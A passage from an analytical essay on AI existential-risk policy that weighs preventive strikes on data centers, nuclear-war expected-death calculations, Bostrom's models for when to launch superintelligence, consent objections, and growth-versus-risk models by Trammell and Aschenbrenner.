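This difference matters because if the United States destroyed China's data centers and then built AGI itself, it would keep its lead, but the risk of extinction from a badly built superintelligence might barely change. In the notation of the survival test, p′ would be close to p. A strike could still lower the risk somewhat if American companies, no longer in a race, took more care. But somebody would have to show that they would do so rather than hurry to finish before China rebuilt. An advocate of the CNAS option therefore can't use Yudkowsky's argument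 about extinction to justify it.

The two fears also lead people to favor different policies. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the American government on an imagined race to AGI with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

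### Risking a real war to prevent a predicted catastrophe

Unlike nuclear weapons, whose effects are roughly known, superintelligence does not yet exist, and experts disagree widely about whether it would kill people. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned after the CNAS report that strikes on China could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called attacking data centers over what they might do "the height of recklessness".

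One early critic of the *Time* article said the plan made sense for Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of extinction above 99% if nothing changes, but was insane for anyone who puts it below 20%. However, the survival test depends mainly on how much of the risk a strike would remove, which neither percentage shows.

Yudkowsky points out that governments have acted on predictions of this kind before. After 1945 many people believed that if every country got nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them. Nobody could prove it, but governments built a system to slow the spread of the weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite their hostility. This is a good precedent for a treaty but a weaker one for airstrikes, because the system has relied mostly on inspections, sanctions and security guarantees.

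Israel's bombings of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 are closer precedents for the strikes, and neither led to a wider war. But Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are weak evidence of what would follow an attack on China.

Another worry is the unilateralist's curse, in which whoever has the most extreme estimate acts alone. Yudkowsky has a reasonable defense, because he is asking governments to agree on a policy, and they will also hear from experts who think he is wrong. The defense is weaker for a government that decides alone to strike.

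### Identifying the target

A data center looks much the same from outside whether it trains a superintelligence or stores photographs, and its owners can switch between the two without changing the building. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Governments have misjudged threats even when they had more time to check. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

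Finding and hitting a data center is easier than finding out what the computers inside are doing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. The attacks cut off power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. The paper also notes that data centers are expensive to hide and often physically vulnerable.

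Yudkowsky's scheme partly avoids the problem. If states track all the important chips and allow them only in supervised buildings, any unsupervised cluster is a violation, and nobody has to judge what is running on it. But the scheme gets harder to operate over time, because better methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs. The cap then has to come down, which brings more ordinary computers under suspicion.

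CNAS can't use this answer, because no such inventory of Chinese chips exists. American officials would have to infer from intelligence how close China was to superintelligence and which buildings mattered. They would probably be least certain before China had finished, when a strike would be most useful.

### A rival can use the same argument

If a possible Chinese AGI justifies bombing China, a possible American AGI seems to justify bombing the United States, whose companies are ahead in developing it. TechRadar raised this objection within days of the CNAS report. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial response in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It warned that the global digital order will collapse once governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids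 a strategic threat. A state newspaper has its own reasons to say this, but Luban made the same point about precedent for preventive war in general.

Supporters of MAIM think the symmetry makes deterrence work. IAPS's usual example is China sabotaging an American project, but it notes that the same reasoning applies to any pair of rivals. Russia, which has little hope of competing in AI, might have more reason to attack than China does.

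Mutual threats may not keep the peace. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence, and they fear confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight, and no agreed point separates normal competition from a bid for dominance. Each side may therefore set its own threshold and misjudge the other's. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its best work, which makes its rival more suspicious.

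Yudkowsky replies that the rule must bind everyone. In the *Time* article, he wanted China to see that the United States was also giving up large training runs and was not seeking an advantage. This is the strongest of the replies, because a rival that copied the reasoning would enforce the same ban. But it depends on the United States stopping its own large training runs, which Stokes's proposal does not require. Stokes assumes that AGI is coming and wants the United States to have it first.

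### What survives a strike

Bombs can destroy buildings and chips, but researchers would still know how to build the system, factories could make more chips, and copies of the trained AI may exist elsewhere. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models how far the destruction of computing hardware would set back American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence. In its model, even extensive attacks delayed progress by only about one to five years. A government could recover much of the lost time by nationalizing the surviving chips and using them all on one project. The paper concludes that relying on physical attacks to maintain a permanent stalemate would be very risky and counterproductive, and it recommends studying milder forms of deterrence, especially those that leave room for a later agreement.

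A strike can also make its target more determined. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons program, although the attack also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Other historians judge the attack more favorably.

Advocates can reply that the threat of further strikes would be permanent, even if the damage could be repaired. If states will destroy every new illegal data center, building one is a waste of money, so a single strike might be enough to deter others. This is plausible in the North Korean case, since North Korea would have stolen its chips and could not easily replace them. But China makes its own chips and could rebuild under air defenses. If each strike delayed China by one to five years, an attacker would have to strike six to thirty times to hold it back for the thirty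 years that Yudkowsky thought safety research might need.

### Counting the expected deaths

Suppose a strike would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% but carry a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the strike would on average save 0.82 billion lives (10% of 8.2 billion) and lose 0.5 billion (10% of 5 billion), a net gain of about 0.32 billion. There would be no net gain if the chance of war were above 16.4%, or if the strike reduced the risk of extinction by less than 6.1 percentage points.

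The figure of 5 billion is close to the upper end of current estimates. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They assumed that international trade in food would stop. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to affect the climate. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos modeled a war between India and Pakistan and found much less cooling than earlier studies had. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every stage between the explosions and the famine.

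The required cut in extinction risk also depends on who is fighting. China has roughly 600 warheads, far fewer than Russia. In Xia and colleagues' scenario with 500 warheads of 100 kilotons each, about 2.7 billion people die, including those killed by the explosions. If the chance of such a war is 10%, a strike would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 3.3 percentage points. In their smallest scenario, with 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, about 280 million people die, and the required cut falls to about a third of a percentage point. North Korea has about half that many bombs, so Yudkowsky's example is much easier to defend than a strike on China, even if North Korea retaliates.

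All these calculations assume that the strike lowers the risk permanently. Suppose it only delays the danger by two years, after which the risk of extinction returns to 20%. The strike then saves no lives in the long run. In the 20% of cases where extinction comes anyway, 8.2 billion people live two years longer, an expected gain of about 3.3 billion years of life. If those killed in the war would otherwise have lived another 40 years each, the expected loss is 20 billion years, about six times as much.

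People could use the two years to make AI safer. If, as McAleese guesses, a year of research removes one percentage point of risk, two years would save about 0.16 billion lives, well short of the 0.5 billion lost. To break even, researchers would need to remove about three points a year. If the strike gave them five years, they would need to remove 1.2 points a year, which is close enough to McAleese's guess that the strike might or might not break even.

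Giving weight to future generations strengthens the case for a strike. If only humanity's long-term survival counts, a strike that permanently cuts the risk from AI from 20% to 10% passes the survival test even if any resulting war would kill everybody, because the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). A strike that delays AI by two years and lowers the risk by two percentage points also passes, provided that the survivors of a nuclear war would face less than a 38% risk of extinction afterwards. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should reject this second strike, but someone who gives great weight to future people might accept it. That would mean accepting a 10% chance of 5 billion deaths in exchange for a small gain that depends on guesses about research progress and recovery from nuclear war.

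Threatening a strike is much less dangerous than carrying one out, if the threat works. If governments back down nine times out of ten, a confrontation carries a 1% chance of war instead of 10%, and even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify it. This is the best argument for announcing the policy in advance. But a ban that has to last for decades may involve many confrontations. With one a year for thirty years, each carrying a 1% chance of war, the chance of at least one war is about 26%, well above the 16.4% at which the original strike stopped being worthwhile. This estimate is too pessimistic if the early confrontations persuade other states not to try, or if most of them involve small countries.

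### Does the belief imply private violence?

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that anyone who really believed AI would kill everyone would use violence against the people building it. They treat this unacceptable conclusion as a reason to reject the belief. The argument became more pressing in 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Two activist groups that oppose advanced AI had reportedly turned the man away because of his interest in violence.

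Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* largely in reply. He calls it deranged to judge whether a superintelligence could kill people by whether someone might use the answer to justify an attack. He also denies that believing in this danger leads to private violence.

Yudkowsky's answer is partly moral. When a law has known penalties, people can avoid force by obeying it, and they know which authorities may use force if they don't. An attack by a private citizen gives them no such protection. He wants Altman to face the same legal ban as everyone else and to fear no violence beyond its enforcement.

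Private attacks also could not avert the danger. If one executive left, the company would appoint another. If one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips it had been using. Stopping 5% of AI research would not prevent 5% of the deaths, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Yudkowsky compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because a child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, however certain the diagnosis. In the survival test, p′ equals p, so the act fails at any level of risk.

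He adds that violence damages the cause, citing evidence that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Several readers challenged this. One argued that successful violent movements tend to hide or justify their violence, so the record understates how often it works. Another had reviewed the research on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. A third rejected the idea that only states can use force in a predictable and principled way, pointing to Parliament's war against Charles I.

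Yudkowsky's point that violence would be futile depends less on these historical disputes than on how the AI industry works, and there he is persuasive. Many companies in several countries are pursuing the same technology with chips that anyone with enough money wants to buy. But futility alone would be a weak reason to condemn violence, because it would no longer apply if one person became indispensable to the technology, while the moral objection would still hold.

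The futility argument also applies to airstrikes. Destroying one data center with a missile while the others keep running achieves no more than arson would. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this problem only because the strike would enforce a ban that had already shut down the other data centers.

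## Building superintelligence because everyone alive will otherwise die

Yudkowsky would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent superintelligence. In a February 2026 paper, Bostrom argued that people alive today might reasonably accept a large risk of extinction to get superintelligence. This surprised many of his readers, because he had spent much of his career warning about extinction and his earlier work helped found longtermism.

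Nick Bostrom's argument starts from the fact that about 170,000 people already die every day. He thinks a superintelligence that pursued human goals could cure every disease and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

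### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. Several writers had compared it to Russian roulette, but someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home healthy, and Bostrom thinks humanity has no such safe option. In his example, a patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live for several more months without an operation, with a small but growing risk of dying on any given day. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on her attitude to risk, how much she values later years, and whether a more skillful surgeon may become available.

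He works out the human equivalent from a person-affecting view, which counts only gains and losses to people who already exist. He sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a computer simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is global life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded down. Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

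If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would be 98.6%.

The largest acceptable risk is much lower if superintelligence extends life by less. Suppose that it doesn't defeat ageing and people get 60 more years instead of 40. The condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the largest acceptable risk is 33%. When a reader of the forum version complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

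In the model, everyone also gets the treatment. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average remaining life would then rise by a little over four hours, even with no risk. Others objected that a launch has more than two possible outcomes. For example, a few powerful people might use a superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death.

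### Choosing a launch date

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. To weigh one against the other, Bostrom assumes a constant yearly death rate m₀ before launch (2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life) and a much lower rate m₁ afterwards (0.07%, or 1,400 years). A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀. Safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year, so after t years the risk is p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r = −ln(1 − g). Someone alive today can then expect to live for another

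E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>)/m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup>(1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m₁

years. The part before the plus sign counts years lived before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Finding the t that maximizes this, and rearranging, gives a simple rule. Launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

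If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p* is 18.6%. The risk takes about eight months to fall to that level from 20%, and a little over nine years from 50%. This table gives the best delay for some other cases.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
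| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For the 31.4-year case Bostrom printed 14.3, an error that a commenter found by running the formula.)

The case for an early launch is stronger when safety research is very slow or very fast, and the longest delays come at rates in between. In the 50% column, research that removes 1% of the risk a year isn't worth waiting for, because people die faster than the system improves. Research that removes 90% of the risk a year removes most of it in under two years, so there is little reason to wait longer.

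These results depend heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which is too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion alive. The model assumes a constant death rate from the start, but most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, p* falls from 18.6% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for the death rate to rise as today's population ages.

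McAleese guesses that a year of research removes one percentage point of risk. If so, another year of research is worth the wait at any level of risk given today's actual death rate, but with a death rate of 2.5% it is worth the wait only if the risk is above about 57%.

### Discounting and caution

The calculations so far count a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years, with a discount rate of 3% a year as his middle case. This shrinks the gain from living to 1,400 enough to lower the now-or-never threshold from 97% to about 44%. In the timing model, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should then wait 29 years instead of launching now.

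He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which makes launching immediately the best choice again. Making that life a thousand times better would add little, because once the benefit is large enough, the best choice depends on the chance of living to receive it. Both a long wait and a failed launch can reduce that chance.

Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. To account for this, he values each extra year somewhat less than the one before, at a rate taken from studies in health economics. With a 50% risk today and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4, leaving a 20.6% risk at launch.

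That is only mild caution. A person with those preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life (counted in discounted years). Many people would surely refuse that too.

### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress just after AGI arrives, followed by diminishing returns.

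In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now. Researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the rapid progress ends. By then the risk has roughly halved, so launching still has about a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

A late pause achieves so much in this model that it can be worth hurrying to reach that point, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, with a 20% risk today and slow safety progress until then, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years.

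The plan requires whoever gets there first to be able to stop. He thinks the best pause might be one where the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he also says any current lead is only a few months. A company in that position couldn't pause for 1.3 years without an agreement or a government order, and everyone would already have given up years of research by hurrying.

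Tests could help decide when to end the pause. Bostrom models a series of tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but not a moderately dangerous one. In the scenario with AGI available now, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. (These averages are higher than before because the starting risk is unknown and could be as high as 99%.) In another scenario, testing shortens the wait and slightly raises the risk. Testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

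### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, and his models treat the launch date as if one person could set it. He also lists ways a real pause might go wrong. Work might move to military projects or less careful countries, chips and algorithms might keep improving so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

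In the forum discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks that it may deserve some weight alongside other moral views and that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without endorsing it.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish a reckless recommendation and then disown it. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis before the one about future generations. The accusation of bad faith seems unfair, since the restriction appears in the paper's subtitle, its abstract and the first sentence of its conclusions. A few lines later, though, Bostrom says without any condition that surgery is the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, and people may quote that sentence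 on its own.

### Dying one by one and dying all at once

"Everyone dies" has two meanings in this argument. Without superintelligence, the people now alive will die over the next century or so, but new generations will replace them. If launching one goes wrong, everyone dies at about the same time and there are no later generations.

In the survival test the later catastrophe is extinction, so deaths from old age don't count toward p. An operation on a dying patient looks attractive because p is close to 100%, but p is much lower for humanity. Ord's estimates, used earlier, put the risk of extinction from causes other than AI at roughly 8% over the century. Even if superintelligence removed all of that risk, a launch that carried more than an 8% risk of extinction would lower humanity's chance of surviving the century. The case for accepting a 20% or 50% risk therefore depends entirely on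 extending the lives of people who already exist.

Waiting also preserves the option to launch later, which a failed launch would remove. The timing model includes this option for people who are still alive, but the real harm of delay is that anyone who dies during the wait loses the chance to benefit from a launch.

One forum critic applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. People in 1800 also faced certain death, and had even fewer years left. If someone had offered them a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of living for centuries, they should have accepted under the now-or-never model, and then probably nobody alive today would have been born. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can reply that people who are never born lose nothing, but most of us would still be glad that our ancestors had no such offer.

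People can care about extinction without counting the interests of unborn people. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want things that years of healthy life don't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch, since a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry for hers. He said the wish for the world to go on belonged in the analysis he had postponed. But that wish is also a preference of existing people, and few people have an opposite wish that would cancel it out.

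Another commenter started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and letting the rest live 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it is better for anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because about 250 million people would survive to continue it.

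Bostrom answered that the simple model identifies only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". He added that there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue. Many moral theories distinguish killing from allowing deaths. But a company that launches a system it believes has a high chance of killing everyone does more than allow progress to continue.

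### Who consents to the operation

Launching superintelligence is more like a surgeon operating on everyone in the world at once, at a time the surgeon chooses, than like a patient deciding to have an operation that risks only her own life.

People alive today would not agree on when to launch superintelligence. According to Bostrom, those who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also says that giving priority to the worst off, as some moral theories do, would make the best launch date earlier.

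Under the rule for p*, the best time to launch depends heavily on a person's age. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year does best to launch once the risk is below about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the model's post-launch death rate. Launching sooner would not make her safer, so if she cares only about how long she lives, she should wait as long as she is still young and research is still reducing the risk at all.

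Häggström thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. Kulveit similarly objects that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a social planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replies that analyzing a patient's choices can help her decide without taking the decision from her. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't establish who may act on the result. At present, a few companies and governments are the most likely to do so.

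Deciding by majority vote would also harm some people. If most people refused the gamble of building superintelligence, an 80-year-old who wanted to take it would lose her only chance of a much longer life. This is a real loss, but a patient's right to choose risky surgery has never included a right to impose it on her neighbors.

The outcome of the vote is hard to predict. Häggström imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most to find the question absurd and hardly any to accept even a 1% chance. If he is right, a defender of the model has to say that people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström considers this an unappealing form of paternalism when everyone's life is at stake.

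On the other side, a commenter pointed out that people have fewer children than they used to and spend little on the distant future. He also cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most participants, without prompting, did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that some people survive. Kent wanted someone to ask the public a similar question. But many more participants did find extinction uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term future. The survey therefore gives only weak support to the idea that people are indifferent to what comes after them, and none to the idea that they would risk their own deaths.

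### Other routes to a longer life

The heart patient has no good alternative to surgery, but several forum critics thought humanity has a good alternative to building superintelligence, because medicine might slow ageing without it. Narrower AI systems could help with the research while posing less danger than a system that can act on its own in every field.

Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against aging would change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live that long. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A critic found this odd in a paper that models safety progress in eight scenarios. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that progress on longevity had been slow so far, and that if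 AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, this was another reason to pause late instead of early.

Critics also raised cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people who die during a long pause could still be revived, and a failed attempt endangers nobody else. Bostrom thinks there is at least a decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough for revival. But he doubts cryonics will affect the timing of superintelligence much, because hardly anyone signs up.

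The speed of medicine also matters after a launch. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Yet in his models the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old on launch day. A superintelligence might design better drugs and trials, but doctors would still need years to see whether a treatment kept people alive for decades.

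Drugs found with AI have so far still needed clinical trials. The company Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to find a drug for lung scarring and then had to take it through ordinary trials. This example involves one drug and no superintelligence, so it shows only that faster discovery doesn't automatically mean faster treatment.

Such a delay makes little difference to someone who values all future years equally. If rejuvenation arrived ten years after the launch, the now-or-never threshold would fall only from 97% to 96%, since the survivors would still have 1,400 years ahead of them. At a 3% discount rate, the threshold would fall from 44% to about 31%.

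### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, goes further than Bostrom in the same forum discussion. He thinks that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that critics avoid facing this harm because it is uncomfortable, even though the people who would die waiting include their own parents. He also rejects the longtermist reply, arguing that if more than 10<sup>23</sup> people might live in the future and each counts fully, everyone alive today would count for almost nothing. He finds any moral view with this implication ghastly.

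Some of the answers were about what counts as harm. One critic said that a delayed cure is a benefit people don't get, not an injury. A patient can sue the factory that gave her cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before discovering the cure. Barnett replied that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head does harm the patient, and that a government that forcibly stops AI research does harm in the same way.

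His reply works if the operation endangers only the patient. If the surgeon's method had a one in ten chance of blowing up the hospital, stopping the operation would be the reasonable choice, even though the patient might die. Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, so the disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk.

Other critics answered that existing people may also benefit from slower development, because rushing could put them out of work, concentrate power in a few hands, or kill them. The timing model supports slower development for many levels of risk, especially when it uses the actual death rate, even though it gives no weight to future generations.

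Barnett is right that it is hard to accept a view on which living people hardly count. But people can give future generations some weight without giving them overwhelming weight, and even a little changes the best launch date considerably. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Their remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

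## Speeding up technology to shorten a dangerous period

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that someone who gives future people the same weight as present ones should accept a very long delay in technology if it makes extinction slightly less likely. He reaches this conclusion despite a seemingly overwhelming case for haste. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and supposed that an advanced civilization could support 10 billion people around each. On these figures, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

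But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of settlement by decades at most. If humanity could use those stars for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose only 1% of the total. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. (He thought speed would matter much more on a person-affecting view, the view behind his 2026 models.)

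This argument for patience works only if delay lowers the risk. If waiting is dangerous, someone who cares only about humanity's survival might want to hurry, even if hurrying makes the next few years more dangerous.

### Less time at each stage

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology that will last 100 years at the current pace, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The risk over the whole stage is about 18%. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 50 years and the risk would be 9.5%.

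Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner developed this idea in "Existential Risk and Growth". Aschenbrenner had shared an early draft, written during a summer fellowship with Trammell supervising, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019). They have since rebuilt the model and changed some of the conclusions. In the December 2025 version, they object that earlier economists compared growth with a perfectly safe standstill. If any dangerous technology already exists, standing still is dangerous too. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, growing faster makes people richer and safer.

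The simplest model comes from the December 2024 version. It assumes that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Learning to engineer viruses might raise it, and learning to make vaccines quickly might lower it. Each level of technology contributes its hazard rate, δ(A), multiplied by the time humanity spends there. Adding up these contributions gives the cumulative risk

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

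and the chance of long-term survival is e<sup>−X</sup>. The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, so doubling it halves the risk from every level that humanity passes through.

Accelerating technology would make the dangerous levels arrive sooner but also end sooner. People living through the acceleration might think it reckless, because the hazard rate would climb. In one example, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and rising, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ahead by ten years' worth of technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip the risk of those ten years. By Bostrom's reckoning, a gain of that size would justify a delay of about seven million years. On the impersonal view, then, the safety gain matters far more than getting the benefits of technology a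 decade early.

The argument, like any hope of long-term survival, depends on the hazard rate eventually falling toward zero. Otherwise, faster progress may only bring the catastrophe sooner. Parfit, and later Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan, thought that we might be living in a temporary "time of perils", in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. Shortening such a period makes sense if a safer one follows.

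Permanent stagnation would leave the hazard rate above zero forever, so a catastrophe would eventually come. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

Stagnation could last a very long time before it ended in catastrophe, though. A commenter on leopold's post suggested that halting growth would remove most of the risk Ord had estimated for the century. Trammell replied in 2020 that most of that risk came from technologies people had yet to develop. If the current hazard rate was 1% per century, he thought, most of it probably came from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles, and halting growth might lower it only to 0.8%. But at 0.8% per century, humanity could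 stagnate for about 2,800 years before the accumulated risk reached 20%. The danger of permanent stagnation is therefore a poor argument against a ten-year pause.

### Why a richer world might be safer

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by imagining a planner who decides each year how much consumption society should give up for safety. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner accepts every dangerous technology that makes them richer. As they get richer, they value another car or holiday less and staying alive more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate rises at first and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists have found in pollution.

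Their simulation starts in about 1949, and the hazard rate peaks a century later at a little under 0.2% a year. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the peak isn't a forecast for 2049.

For humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the hazard rate also has to fall fast enough. If each doubling of consumption always added the same amount to people's well-being, the planner would lower the hazard rate roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so a catastrophe would still eventually be certain. For the hazard rate to fall fast enough, the value of extra consumption must decline faster than in this example. The authors think it does, and cite several economic studies.

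Rich countries seem to buy more safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of research spending and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has risen sharply since 1970. But much of this spending protects the people who pay for it, whereas a country that prevents human extinction mostly benefits foreigners and people not yet born. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly underestimates safety spending as they define it, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work aimed mainly at smaller disasters.

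### When each new step is dangerous

The models so far include only state risk, but developing new technologies also brings transition risk. Suppose scientists will do ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying civilization. The total risk is 9.6% whether they take 100 years or 50. If rushing makes them careless and doubles the risk of each experiment, the total rises to 18.3%.

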